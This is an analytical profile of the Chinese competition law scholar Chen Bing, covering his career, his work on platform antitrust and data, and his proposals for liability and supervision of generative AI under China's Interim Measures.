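# The career and work of Chen Bing (陈兵), competition law scholar at Nankai University

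## Career, research centres and public roles

Chen Bing (陈兵, born 1980) is a professor of law at Nankai University in Tianjin and director of the university's Competition Law Research Center. His field is economic law, which in China roughly means the law the state uses to regulate markets. His early articles deal with taxation, consumers and the history of American antitrust. He then turned to digital platforms and data, and since 2023 he has written about how China should regulate generative AI and the market for large AI models.

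Chen came to AI through his work on digital platforms. In an English-language column, *Antitrust Regulation Insight*, Chen and Fu list the complaints that led to antitrust action against platforms: "either-or" terms that force a merchant to choose one platform, self-preferencing (a platform favours its own products over those of rivals), the monopolization of data, and algorithmic discrimination and abuse. Most of these concern data or algorithms, and an AI developer needs both. Chen (2024), in *我国数字经济高质量发展的法治维度及展开*, an article on law and the digital economy, counts data, algorithms and computing power as that economy's factors of production. He has spent years studying who controls such inputs and whether others can get access to them, and the same questions apply to companies that build AI models. He also took up AI fairly early. In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, his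 English staff profile at Nankai University, *Chen Bing* (2021), already gave his research field as the challenges that big data and AI pose to economic law.

### What competition law does

Competition law exists to keep companies competing when they would earn more by not doing so. China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 1 August 2008, covers monopoly agreements, such as rivals agreeing on prices; abuse of a dominant market position, such as shutting out competitors; and mergers that restrict or may restrict competition, such as a dominant company buying its rivals. Being large is not in itself illegal. Showing that a company is dominant normally requires first defining the "relevant market", meaning the products that buyers would accept as substitutes. The usual test is whether buyers would switch if the price rose slightly. In *数据要素市场高质量发展的竞争法治推进*, an article on markets for data, Chen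 and Zhao (2021) describe the purpose of competition law as a fair and free competitive order, and they count government among the threats to it. When a local authority keeps out firms from other provinces, which Chinese lawyers call administrative monopoly, it can do as much damage as a cartel.

By the end of October 2020, twelve years after China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect, the authorities had not publicly penalised a single Chinese internet company under it. Chen had already published several articles on platforms and data sharing by then, before enforcement made the subject popular.

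The Anti-Unfair Competition Law also matters for his work. It covers specific unfair practices, such as hijacking a rival's web traffic, and applies whether or not the offender dominates a market. The legislature revised it in 2025. Sun Jin, a law professor at Wuhan University, surveys the changes in *数字经济时代《反不正当竞争法》的数字化变革* (2025) and highlights new rules on data and on platforms that abuse a stronger bargaining position or their own rules.

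### From Jilin to Nankai

Chen's education is the least documented part of his background. Neither Nankai's English profile nor Competition Policy International's *Bing Chen*, an undated biography from a publisher on competition law, names a degree, a university where he studied or a year of graduation. In 2014 he won special funding from the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation, which supports people who already have a doctorate. This suggests that he had one by then, but it is unclear where he earned it.

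The firm dates begin at Jilin University in Changchun, in China's north-east. A Jilin scheme for outstanding young teachers supported him from 2014 to 2016, so he was teaching there by 2014 at the latest. By December 2016, at about 36, he was a full professor in its law school and supervised doctoral students. That much comes from the author note to Chen and Cheng (2016), in *美国城镇化进程中财税法治功能考察与启示*, an article about taxation and the growth of American towns. (Several Chinese academics share the name 陈兵. The notes to his Jilin and Nankai articles agree on the year of birth and on a home town, Jingzhou in Hubei province, which settles that this is one man.)

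The article is a fair example of Chen's early method, though its subject is far from AI. Chen and his co-author Cheng Qian, then a doctoral student at Jilin, asked what Chinese towns whose duties had outgrown their revenue could learn from American tax history. They argued that American towns could pay for water, roads and libraries because they had their own taxes, above all the property tax, under rules that state constitutions fixed and residents could contest. For China, they proposed a statute dividing powers between central and local government, budgets open to the public, and steadier taxes for local government.

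Chen and Cheng give orderly local taxation much of the credit for the doubling of the urban share of the American population between 1880 and 1930, to 56 per cent. Their historical argument is only suggestive, because industry was also growing in those decades and they do not compare states with different tax rules, which might have separated the two causes. They are more careful about drawing lessons for China, writing that American practice would be hard to apply there directly.

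Chen held two appointments in Korea alongside his professorships in China. He was a visiting researcher at Seoul National University's Asia-Pacific law institute from October 2015 to October 2017, and had a post at Inha University Law School from February 2017 to February 2019.

Chen moved to Nankai between December 2016 and October 2018, most probably in 2017, because Nankai's programme for a hundred young academic leaders supported him from 2017 to 2023. The October 2018 date comes from *美国药品领域反向支付的反垄断司法经验解读与启示* (Chen, 2018). That paper is about medicines, but his work on AI returns to the same underlying problem of how far the law should let a company keep the reward of an invention if keeping it means shutting others out.

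Chen's example is the "reverse payment", in which the owner of a drug patent sues a company that wants to sell a cheap copy, then pays that same company to keep the copy off the market for a while. An American statute of 1984, the Hatch-Waxman Act, makes such deals attractive because the first company to challenge a patent successfully gets 180 days in which no other copy may enter the market. If the patent owner pays that company to delay, the other companies have to wait too. In one case Chen discusses, the patent owner agreed to pay 40 million dollars a year.

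American courts disagreed about these deals. Some condemned them outright and others allowed anything within the scope of the patent, until in 2013 the Supreme Court told judges to weigh harm against benefit case by case. Chen prefers a rule in between, under which the court presumes a deal illegal unless the companies prove that it helps competition. He concedes that American courts seldom use this approach because its outcomes are unpredictable, and that the problem had barely appeared in China, where generic drugs made up more than 95 per cent of some 189,000 drug approvals.

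In 2018 the government merged its three antitrust enforcers into a new State Administration for Market Regulation, which also took in the drug regulator. Chen doubted that such a large body could easily balance patents against competition, and he wanted the courts to play a larger role.

By November 2021 he headed the Economic Law Department of Nankai's law school. Nankai University credits him with supervising one doctoral graduate, at Jilin, and 42 other postgraduates, although its breakdown of 28 at Jilin and 15 at Nankai adds up to 43. He still had one doctoral student at Jilin then, as well as six doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers at Nankai. Students and former students regularly co-author his publications. Zhao Bingyuan, his co-author on data markets, was a master's student at Nankai at the time.

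### The centres

Chen is based at Nankai's Competition Law Research Center. In 2018 he was executive director of the university's Competition Law and Policy Research Center, very likely the same body under an earlier name, and by 2021 he was director. On 21 November 2021 he chaired a seminar there on regulating the digital economy, the fourth in a series of interdisciplinary salons. According to Nankai University's *The Seminar on "The Multifaceted Phase and Multiple Tools* (2021), economists, computer scientists, journalism scholars, practising lawyers and media professionals took part, on campus and online. They discussed a draft amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law, which the legislature adopted the following June, and two laws that had taken effect that autumn, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

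Chen ran at least two of the three bodies that hosted the event. These were his own centre and the law school's Justice and Society Research Center, which Nankai University calls the Center for Judicial and Social Studies in this account. The third was a competition-governance laboratory that Nankai shares with the Tianjin Municipal Market Supervision and Administration Commission. Nankai does not name the laboratory's head. Because market regulators enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law in China, the laboratory gives Chen's centre a formal tie to officials who apply the law he writes about.

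Chen's link to the Digital Economy Interdisciplinary Science Center is looser. He lists it as an affiliation in his 2024 article on the digital economy, after the law school and the Competition Law Research Center, but nothing suggests that he runs it. The centre, one of ten interdisciplinary centres at the university, opened on 22 June 2022 under Tong Jiadong. Nankai University's *NKU Digital Economy Interdisciplinary Science Center Inaugurated* (2022) describes a programme covering basic theory, digital firms and industries, and governance. The university's president spoke of the centre mainly as a gathering of economists.

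It is unclear how many of these posts he holds in 2026. The most recent dated evidence is from 2024. It consists of that article and a July preprint, *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which he and Jiaying Chen gave the competition law centre as their affiliation. The latest evidence that he headed the department and the Justice and Society Research Center is from 2021.

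### Societies, reviewing and grants

As of November 2021, Chen belonged to the China Law Society's research society for economic law, the China Business Law Research Society and the China Association for Fiscal and Tax Law, and was vice president of the fiscal law society in Tianjin. He also assessed both applications and completed projects for the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), one of the country's main public funders of research. Competition Policy International lists all these roles without a date.

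Neither biography lists an advisory post with a regulator, which would be stronger evidence of influence than any of this. The closest equivalents are the laboratory shared with Tianjin's regulator and a research commission from the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. The commission dates from 2023, when China issued the Interim Measures, its first dedicated rules for generative AI services. Chen credits the commission in his 2024 article. It shows that the court was willing to pay for research by him or his group, but not that judges followed the advice.

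His funding follows the change of subject. These are the outside grants that his articles acknowledge:

| Year | Funder | Project | Acknowledged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Jilin Province social science fund | General project | Chen and Cheng |
| 2014 | China Postdoctoral Science Foundation | Special funding | Chen and Cheng |
| 2015 | Ministry of Justice | Project for young and mid-career scholars on the rule of law and legal theory | Chen and Cheng |
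| 2015–2016 | Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies | International scholar exchange | Chen and Cheng |
| 2015–2017 | China Postdoctoral Science Foundation | International exchange | Chen |
| 2019 | Ministry of Education | Human rights standards in global competition over data | Chen and Zhao |
| 2019 | National Social Science Fund | The digital economy and the rule of law in competition | Chen and Zhao |
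| 2023 | Supreme People's Court | Major judicial research project | Chen |

Neither biography lists Chen's books, but the National Social Science Fund grant came from a "late-stage" scheme, which pays scholars to finish manuscripts that are already largely written. He therefore probably had a book on the digital economy and competition law well advanced by 2019, though its final title, publisher and year are unconfirmed.

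## Consumers, platforms and data

Chen wrote about consumers before he wrote about platforms or AI, and much of his later work still concerns how much the law should protect them. Article 1 of the Anti-Monopoly Law leaves this open to argument because it lists consumer interests alongside fair competition, efficiency and the public interest, and these aims can conflict. For example, a merger may cut costs but leave buyers with fewer sellers, and a price war lowers prices now but may drive out companies that would have kept them down later.

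Chen (2013), *Consumer Protection in the Context of Modern Antimonopoly Law*, appeared five years after the law came into force. The journal's record names the author only as 陈兵, with no university, but the article is almost certainly his. In a 2019 article in the same journal, he cites another 2013 article by a 陈兵, on how antitrust enforcement and consumer protection can develop together, and it is unlikely that two namesakes wrote on so narrow a subject in the same year. He cites the other 2013 article for the view that making businesses stronger is an important part of protecting consumers, and he reaches the same conclusion in 2019.

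### The 2019 article on consumers and AI

*人工智能场景下消费者保护理路反思与重构* (2019) is Chen's earliest known paper on AI, although he already had a 2018 grant from Tianjin for a project on competition law in the age of AI. He used "AI" to mean systems that calculate, predict and search using the data people generate when they shop.

Chen criticized China's revised consumer protection law, which took effect in March 2014. It gives rights to buyers and duties to sellers, on the assumption that the buyer is the weaker party. Chen thought this assumption was becoming outdated because buyers can now easily compare products, track parcels and complain in public, so sellers have lost much of their advantage in information. Companies also use data about what people buy to decide what to make, which turns the consumer into a "prosumer", part buyer and part producer. Merchants on large platforms are weak too, because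 the platform sets the rules for both buyers and sellers.

He therefore wanted the law to stop favouring consumers and balance their interests against those of sellers. Overprotection, he wrote, had given consumers a "giant baby" mentality. They would gain rights over their data, such as moving it to another service or having it erased, but would also take on duties. Protection would depend less on government and more on consumer groups, companies and trade associations. These changes would rest on a national credit system, built on consumption data, that would record the conduct of both buyers and sellers.

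His main example is the rule that lets people who buy goods at a distance return them within seven days without giving a reason. Chen says that the law put no real check on this right and that buyers abuse it at the merchants' expense, but he gives no figures for how often that happens. The provision, which he quotes in full, does contain several checks: the goods must be intact, the buyer normally pays the return postage, and the exceptions include custom-made and perishable goods. He may be right that these checks are too weak, but he doesn't show it.

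Chen's later work weakens the 2019 article's larger claim. Algorithmic discrimination, one of the complaints on Chen and Fu's 2022 list, includes using a customer's data to charge that customer more. *Legal Practices and Development Direction for Anti-Monopoly Supervision of Data in China* (Chen and Liu, 2023) describes platforms that offer free services in order to track users' preferences and daily lives in real time. Buyers know more about goods than they used to, but platforms now know far more about buyers, and the 2019 article gives that imbalance little weight. One of its examples of consumer power is the rise of Meituan, a platform that grew out of group buying. In October 2021 the market regulator fined Meituan for forcing merchants to deal with it exclusively.

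There seems to be no published rebuttal of the article. The best objection is in one of Chen's own footnotes, which cites the Italian scholar Guido Smorto on how platforms use standard terms, system design and algorithms to steer both buyers and sellers, and on doubts that the market will correct this. If Smorto's point is right, Chen's thesis is limited to the relation between a buyer and a small merchant, where it is plausible. The buyer is still weak against the platform that connects them, and a credit system would give its operator even more data about buyers. For reasons of space, Chen also left out people with impaired judgement, the consumers who most need the law's help.

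His idea of putting reviews into the credit record may also deter buyers from writing honest bad reviews, for fear of getting a mark for a "malicious" one. Honest bad reviews are a large part of the power that Chen says consumers have gained.

### Platform antitrust after the campaign

By September 2022, when Chen and Fu wrote their column, China had gone from almost no antitrust enforcement against internet companies to a great deal. In December 2020 the market regulator fined companies for the first time for failing to report digital mergers. In July 2021 it blocked Tencent's plan to merge the game-streaming sites Huya and Douyu, and it ordered Tencent to restore competition in online music after an earlier takeover. In the music case, the order mattered more than the fine, which was only 500,000 yuan. Across the economy, the authorities dealt with 176 monopoly cases in 2021 and imposed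 fines of 23.586 billion yuan.

Chen and Fu approve of nearly all of this, in language close to that of the official documents they cite. Their one real warning is that "strengthening antitrust" should not turn into a campaign against platforms alone. They argue that antitrust is one part of regulating platforms, and that penalties are one part of antitrust, along with court cases and companies' own compliance. They want more ex ante regulation, such as the meetings before the November sales at which officials tell platforms what to avoid. They also want a real-time digital link between regulators and platforms, but don't explain what data it would carry or who would oversee the regulators.

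The warning still holds, as "either-or" terms, for instance, also appear outside the internet. One of the model antitrust cases in *最高人民法院发布2026年人民法院反垄断典型案例* (Supreme People's Court, 2026) involved a wholesale market that tripled a vegetable trader's service fee because he also sold at a rival market. The trial court in Changsha awarded him 408,195 yuan for the excess fees, plus lost business and legal costs.

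Enforcement has also moved in the direction Chen and Fu suggested, whether or not their work influenced it. GMT8 Press' *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026) reports 22 concluded monopoly cases and 653 million yuan in fines for 2025. Fines were higher in 2021 mostly because of Alibaba and Meituan, which accounted for more than four-fifths of that year's total. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *蛇年回顾* (2026), finds that abuse-of-dominance cases now centre on utilities and medicines, while officials handle platforms partly through unfair-competition law and "soft" measures.

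### Data as a source of market power

Chen and Liu's column of December 2023 deals with the narrower problem of "data monopolies", which they are not sure exist. Chinese officials had complained of them since 2020, when the country's chief banking regulator used the phrase about financial technology companies. The revised Anti-Monopoly Law forbids companies to use data or algorithms to engage in monopolistic conduct, but neither the law nor the guidelines set out how to recognise a data monopoly.

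They doubt that data is comparable to a mine or a railway, because several companies can hold and use the same data at once, and old data may be worth little. Holding a great deal of data therefore doesn't by itself make a company dominant, and a regulator has to look at the data's value, type and validity. Defining the market is also difficult, because the usual price test doesn't work well for a free service. Economists can instead ask how users would react to a small fall in quality, but quality is harder to measure than price.

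Chen and Liu still think that regulators should step in earlier, because fines come too late and deter too little. Their evidence is that Alibaba and Meituan gained more in market value after their fines than the fines had cost them. This was true in the first days of trading, when investors were relieved that the penalties were not worse, but by the time the column came out, both companies had lost more than half their market value since being fined. Because that fall had many causes, the share prices don't show whether the fines worked.

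Chen and Liu's other example, the 2016 purchase of Uber's Chinese business by the ride-hailing company Didi, is much better. The deal left Didi with 15 million drivers and 300 million registered users, but it fell below the turnover thresholds for merger review, and the investigation that followed found no violation. A young digital company can have a huge number of users and very little revenue, so a turnover threshold will miss the deals that worry them.

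Chen (2026) developed this further in a newspaper column, *美欧未达标准申报制度对我国反垄断的启示*, which compared how America and Europe deal with mergers below the notification thresholds. American agencies can sue years after a deal closes. The European Commission has had less power to review such deals since the EU's top court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that member states can refer a deal to it only if they could review the deal themselves.

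China's regulator can already demand a filing for a small deal if it has evidence of harm to competition. That power has mattered more since January 2024, when the government raised the filing thresholds, in one case to 12 billion yuan of combined worldwide turnover. Chen wants the regulator to specify what evidence is enough, consider the price paid and the loss of potential rivals, and treat a string of small purchases as one deal. He also wants a time limit for challenging completed deals. This is some of his most practical work because it offers a rule that a company could apply before signing.

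He is less convincing on Europe's approach to platforms. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance (ex ante) on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on. Chen and Liu call the Act politicised and say that it seems to target only foreign companies. None of the first gatekeepers was European, but few European platforms are big enough to qualify, and in 2024 the Commission added Amsterdam-based Booking.com, whose parent company is American. Chen and Liu also want ex ante rules for China, so they object to how strict the European rules are and which companies they cover.

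### Platform interconnection

For years, users of Tencent's messaging app WeChat could not open product links from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao by tapping them. In July 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began pressing the companies to open up to one another. Chen has written about platform interconnection with Zhang Haodong and with Lin Siyu, and the column with Liu shows how the policy fits his view of data.

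Chen and Liu reason that a free service brings in users, whose behaviour produces data. The platform uses the data to improve the service and sell targeted advertising, which brings in more users and more money. A newcomer has no such supply, so the data becomes a barrier to entry, and punishing the platform afterwards does not give the newcomer any data. Chen and Liu therefore favour acting "at the source", by getting data to move between companies through exchanges, registration and trading rules. Once rivals can obtain the data, they can compete on what they do with it, and the same data gets used more than once. Data is easy to share because it can be copied, which is also why Chen and Liu doubt that anyone can monopolise it.

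Chen and Liu do not call for a general duty to open up. In competition law, an "essential facility" is something that rivals cannot do without and cannot build themselves, such as the only port on an island, and some legal systems require its owner to share it. Chen and Liu think that data can hardly qualify, because it is unclear whether the barrier is ever impossible to overcome. Sharing must also comply with the laws on personal information and data security. The ministry's campaign drew the market regulator into questions about when a platform may refuse to deal with others, and Chen and Liu worry that the two bodies could give companies conflicting orders.

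Critics of interconnection raise security first. Tencent accepted the policy in 2021 but said it would proceed in stages and treat security as a minimum requirement. An outside link can lead to a fraudulent page, and a shared database gives thieves another way to steal data. Security is a much stronger argument against sharing user data than against allowing outside links, but a company that profits from a closed system has an obvious reason to treat the two as one issue.

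The other objection is that forced sharing could discourage investment. In a 2004 case about telephone networks, the US Supreme Court gave the classic version of this argument, that a company has less reason to build something it must share, and its rivals have less reason to build their own if they can wait to use it. How much this matters for data depends on where the data came from. A company that paid to survey every road in a country may not do so again if it has to give away the map. A free app would still record what people tap on, because that data is a by-product of running the app. Chen and Liu answer neither objection in their column, though this distinction would have helped them.

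Progress has been slow. Taobao started accepting Tencent's payment service in September 2024, three years after the ministry's campaign began, and this change opened up payments but not data.

### Four branches of law, and the criminal one

In his 2024 article on the digital economy, Chen tried to combine these ideas in a four-part scheme. Supervision should be routine instead of campaign-based, and should follow the principle of classified and graded supervision. Legislation should fill the gaps in market law. Judges should take a dynamic view of competition, considering how conduct will affect future rivals and products as well as present market shares, and should be cautious about new practices whose effects are not yet visible. Government should lead compliance efforts, with companies, trade associations and consumers taking part.

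Chen's advice that judges wait to see what a new practice does is the most open to dispute of these. Waiting is sensible if markets correct themselves, but it helps the leading company if an early lead in data lasts, which was Chen's own reason in 2023 for acting early. The two positions are consistent only if regulators act first and courts hold back.

His recent writing on supervision is more concrete. The market regulator finished 706 merger reviews in 2025, nearly 10 per cent more than the year before, and has handed simple cases to a growing number of provinces. In another column, Chen (2026), in *经营者集中审查专项行动是促进监管能力提升的契机*, wants separate guidance for fields such as semiconductors and digital platforms, training so that provinces decide like cases alike, and checks on whether companies keep the promises that won them approval. Some reviewers, he says, have cared more about the review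 than about what happened afterwards. (The two merger columns, from July 2026, also settle a point about his career: he still directs the Competition Law Research Center and is now a vice-dean of the law school.)

In June 2025 he went further in an article on the market regulator's website. He called on the authorities to activate criminal liability for severe monopolistic conduct as a stronger deterrent, according to MLex's *Criminal sanctions against monopolistic behavior should be used, top China scholar argues* (2025).

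"Activate" is an odd word because there is little criminal liability to activate. Under the 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law, conduct that amounts to a crime leads to criminal responsibility, but the criminal law has no offence of monopoly. Prosecutors can use related offences, such as bid rigging or forced trading. In one of the Supreme People's Court's 2026 model cases, a company had received a criminal fine for forced trading, and the court held that this generally does not rule out an antitrust fine as well. But the legislature would have to create a new offence before prosecutors could charge an ordinary price-fixing cartel.

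Chinese scholars disagree about whether monopolistic conduct should be a crime. Jin Shanming (2017), in *论垄断行为入罪化的限度*, argued that civil and administrative liability already deterred enough and that criminal law should be a last resort. *A Study on the Establishment of China's Criminal Anti-Monopoly Liability System*, submitted to its journal in May 2022, argues the opposite and proposes putting the offences in the criminal code. Each side can find support in the 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law. It added a clause on crime, but it also introduced fines of up to one million yuan for individuals responsible for a monopoly agreement, which someone of Jin's view could cite as a reason not to add prison sentences. The usual reply is that fines deter managers less than prison would, because an employer can quietly reimburse them.

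So far China has relied on administrative penalties. The first personal fine under the revised law was 500,000 yuan, in a Shanghai medicines case in March 2025, according to Yicai's editorial *穿透到底、追责到人* (2026). That June, the month of Chen's article, Tianjin's regulator fined the organiser of a cartel in pharmaceutical ingredients 5 million yuan. In August 2026 the national regulator published draft guidelines on personal liability. According to Lin Lili in the *People's Daily* (2026), the draft covers managers who directed, approved or tolerated an agreement, even if they have since left the company, and provides for strict treatment where data security is at stake. Yicai's editorial expects criminal legislation to follow at some point, but nobody has adopted Chen's proposal.

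### Low prices

In his latest writing on platforms, Chen returns to consumers and price wars. Chinese platforms have spent heavily on discounts to take customers from one another. In *规范电商平台补贴的域外经验及对我国启示*, a column of 16 August, Chen (2026) accepts that shoppers gain at first, but argues that over time the discounts drive out small platforms and shops, leave companies too little profit to invest, and reduce the market to a few large companies. He wants the law to define long-running low-price subsidies as "predatory", with measurable limits. A subsidy might count as predatory if it lasted beyond a set period or pushed the price below the average cost in the market.

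Chen's cost test is poor. Competition authorities normally compare a company's price with its own costs, because an efficient company can sell below the market average and still make money. Chen's rule would penalize that company for its efficiency, and its customers would pay more. Many authorities and courts also consider whether the company could later raise prices to recover its losses, because otherwise buyers keep the discount. Chen says regulators should leave ordinary promotions alone, but a fixed limit makes that harder.

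The foreign measures he cites don't support his argument much either, because none of them makes it illegal to sell cheaply for a long time. Europe's new charge on small parcels closes a customs loophole, its 200 million euro fine on the shopping app Temu was for unsafe products, and a Korean fine on the same company was for fake limited-time offers.

Government policy nevertheless supports Chen's current view that the state should stop platforms from selling to consumers too cheaply. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law has banned "involution-style" competition, the official term for ruinous price-cutting, since October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's guide *中国反垄断法发展动态*. In September 2026 a vice-minister at the market regulator promised cost investigations of companies that engage in malicious low-price competition and further rules on platform pricing, according to the Global Times article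 *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). Chen's support for intervention is a change from 2019, when he expected consumers to end up in command of the market.

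## How he would regulate generative AI

Chen worries mainly that the state will regulate generative AI too heavily, although he wants it to do more about low prices on platforms. He explains why in two English papers. He wrote the first, *China's Legal Practices Concerning Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (Chen and Chen, 2024), with Jiaying Chen. It began as a preprint, and the journal *Laws* published the final version in September 2024. In February 2025 he posted the second, *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (2025), which he wrote alone about the Interim Measures.

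The 2025 paper is the older of the two texts. Its newest sources date from mid-2023, and it still treats the EU's AI Act as a proposal. It is probably a translation of something Chen wrote in Chinese in 2023. One heading has "ex-ante censorship" where he plainly means "review", and the Chinese word *shencha* covers both. The *Laws* article shares some of its reasoning almost word for word, including a warning that badly designed checks before release would slow research and training. Both papers therefore reflect his thinking in 2023 more than his views today. He had taken his main position by April 2023, when he published two columns in *China Business News* within two weeks of the first draft of the Interim Measures.

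### What the Interim Measures require

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China. They do not cover research or a company's internal use of a model. *平衡与发展*, a note by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) for the law firm Han Kun, describes this as a large relief for developers, because the April draft had not clearly excluded either.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which may run a chatbot or sell access to a model through a programming interface. It must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Once the service is running, it must label generated images and video, handle complaints, and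 keep minors from becoming dependent on it. When the provider finds illegal content, which ranges from pornography and terrorism to material that harms the national image, it must stop generating the content, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter.

Article 9 matters most for Chen's argument. It makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content and, where personal information is involved, as a processor of that information. A producer is normally whoever writes or publishes something, so the rule treats a company as the author of what its chatbot writes. The provider must also sign an agreement with registered users setting out each side's rights and duties.

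The April draft was harsher. It required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. Chen approves of the change, because a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones and companies would have had to check its output by hand. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating illegal content. Chen says the drafters deleted this provision, but Article 14 keeps the duty to retrain and drops only the deadline. His suggestion to test whether the retraining worked is still a good one.

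Chen and Chen present the Interim Measures as preventive supervision. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) thinks the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants growth. The exemption for research and the weaker duty on accuracy support her view. The security assessments and the long list of banned content are real constraints, but they protect the state and public order more than people harmed by a chatbot.

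### The risks

In the 2025 paper, Chen sorts the risks of generative AI into legal, ethical and social ones. The legal risks are that training copies protected works, that personal data leaks, and that the few companies able to afford large models come to dominate the market. As an example of a leak, he says OpenAI admitted that a fault in March 2023 may have exposed the payment details of 12 per cent of ChatGPT's paying subscribers, but OpenAI's figure was 1.2 per cent of those active during a nine-hour window.

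He divides the ethical risks by stage. During development, a model can pick up prejudice from the human writing it learns from. In use, people can pass off its work as their own or as real. Chen gives the example of a photographer who won a prize at a Sony contest and then revealed that AI had made the picture. After something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the designers, distributors or users are to blame. Evidence is also hard to produce, because even experts cannot fully explain how the algorithm reached its result.

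The social risks are false output, unreliability and weak human control. A chatbot may invent an answer when its training data doesn't contain one. It also performs unevenly on complex matters such as court decisions, and a small error can spread widely because so many services rely on the same technology. Chen points out that human control is weak because developers no longer write the rules a model follows. They correct its mistakes afterwards and cannot predict what it will produce.

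He then matches each risk to a cause and a remedy. He blames weak control on a lack of rules and proposes stricter supervision. He blames false output and unreliability on immature training techniques and proposes developing the technology faster. He suggests that enough computing power could greatly reduce the risks. This is too hopeful. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people then trust it with more important work, and Chen himself says that control and ability become harder to balance as AI becomes more general.

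### Europe, America and Britain

Chen wants China to regulate AI less strictly than Europe but more strictly than America. In his account, the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, bans the worst and requires measures such as human oversight for "high-risk" ones. He reports the complaint that this costs companies too much, but he also considers the Act weak in letting providers assess their own high-risk systems. He says America relied on companies' self-discipline and on documents without legal force, such as the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Britain's 2023 white paper set out principles without adding duties. Chen calls that approach flexible but vague, and doubts that officials would have the resources to judge risk case by case.

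He concludes that each approach suits the place that chose it and that the strict and lenient models are moving closer together. As evidence of convergence, the *Laws* article cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which tightened American oversight of AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, find that national approaches have diverged. Chen's forecast has not held up, but his comparison still helps explain what he wants to avoid.

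### Security, reliability and controllability

Chen proposes that the law should aim for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable. Security covers both the system, which should be protected from data leaks and tampering with its training, and the people responsible for it. Companies would encrypt their databases and train their staff, while government would provide infrastructure and clear rules. He would excuse providers from some liability after a malicious attack. This is hard to reconcile with the *Laws* article, which counts the ability to withstand malicious attacks as part of what makes AI trustworthy.

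A reliable system makes accurate and fair decisions and complies with the law and ethical norms. Chen accepts that AI will always have flaws, so he wants the standard to rise as the technology improves.

Controllability means people decide whether and how AI generates something. To achieve it, Chen would have providers assess the risks that remain after all other precautions, filter what the system produces, let users report problems, and give trained professionals more access than the general public. These precautions are sensible for a chatbot, but they mostly control what users can get from a system and would do less to restrain one that acted by itself. Chen says the person who decides may be a provider, a user or a regulator, but he doesn't say whose decision prevails when they disagree.

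### Who answers for a false rumour

An invented example shows how far Chen's rules on liability would depart from Article 9. The owner of a noodle shop asks a chatbot to write a post claiming that a rival's food has put twelve people in hospital, which he knows is false. The chatbot writes it, he publishes it on social media, and the rival loses customers.

The owner is liable either way, because he published the lie. Under Article 9, as Chen reads it, the company behind the chatbot is also responsible for the text as its producer, even though the lie came from the owner. The Interim Measures contain no rules on damages, so the rival would have to sue under civil law, and Chen concedes that the law is unclear on whether the provider or the user should pay. Under Chen's proposal, the owner would count as the producer because he deliberately induced the false text. The company would be liable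 only if it failed to delete the text in time and tell the owner to delete it too.

Chen adapts the safe harbor that already protects websites hosting other people's posts. The provider could restore a deleted text if the user denied that it was unlawful. If a court later found the text unlawful, a provider that had deleted it and not restored it would not be liable. A user who had refused to delete it, or a provider that had restored it on its own initiative, would be. A liable provider would have to promise that the model would not generate the same content again. Chen thinks a promise covering "similar" content would be too vague for ordinary cases, at least until the technology improves.

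Deletion would do little for the rival in the example, because the rumour is on social media and the chatbot company can remove only its own copy. Chen notes that generated text often stays private between provider and user, and treats this as a reason to ask less of the provider. This privacy is at least as good a reason to doubt that the procedure would work, since victims can't complain about text they have never seen.

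The proposal works less well if the noodle-shop owner is honest. Suppose he asks whether the rival's food is safe, the chatbot invents the twelve patients, and he believes it and warns his friends. He did not induce the false answer, and the company is not liable until someone complains, so the rival may have nobody to claim from for the damage already done. Websites have a safe harbor because someone else wrote the post. Chen argues that AI providers deserve one even more because their systems are more autonomous than a website, but that autonomy is why there may be no human author to hold responsible.

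Chen would not extend this protection to all content. A provider would be directly responsible for content that breached China's basic political principles, discriminated by race or promoted cults, and the *Laws* article would have it screen in advance for terrorism and obscenity. He reasons that companies can filter such material. But providers would then face strict duties where the state or public order is at risk and much lighter ones where the victim is a private person.

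For ordinary harm, he prefers fault-based liability, under which the provider pays only if it was careless or acted deliberately. Chen and Chen argue that people's values and intentions shape an algorithm at every stage, so a court can look for fault in how people designed and deployed it. They also want "preventive liability", under which companies must act against foreseeable risks before anyone is hurt. To avoid stifling new products, they would let courts choose remedies that fall somewhere between banning a service and tolerating all the harm it does.

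Fault is hard to prove when the evidence is inside a model that nobody can fully explain. Chen describes a possible answer in his section on Europe. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume that a provider's fault caused the harm and order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. He doesn't recommend it for China, although in 2018 he had favoured a similar shift in the burden of proof for drug-patent deals. (The European Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive two days before Chen submitted his paper.)

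Other Chinese scholars accept part of his case. The article *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* also backs fault-based liability and rejects strict liability. But it finds that notice and deletion fail systematically for generative AI, and proposes adding a duty to actively prevent harm. This rule is better because it keeps Chen's protection for careful companies without making victims wait for a complaint procedure.

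It is also unclear which company counts as the provider. Qin (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, points out that one company now often builds a large model and others build applications on it, and argues that the Interim Measures fit an earlier kind of AI. Chen and Chen say that the maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use and should answer only for reasonably foreseeable risks, but they don't divide the duties between the model's maker and the company that runs the application.

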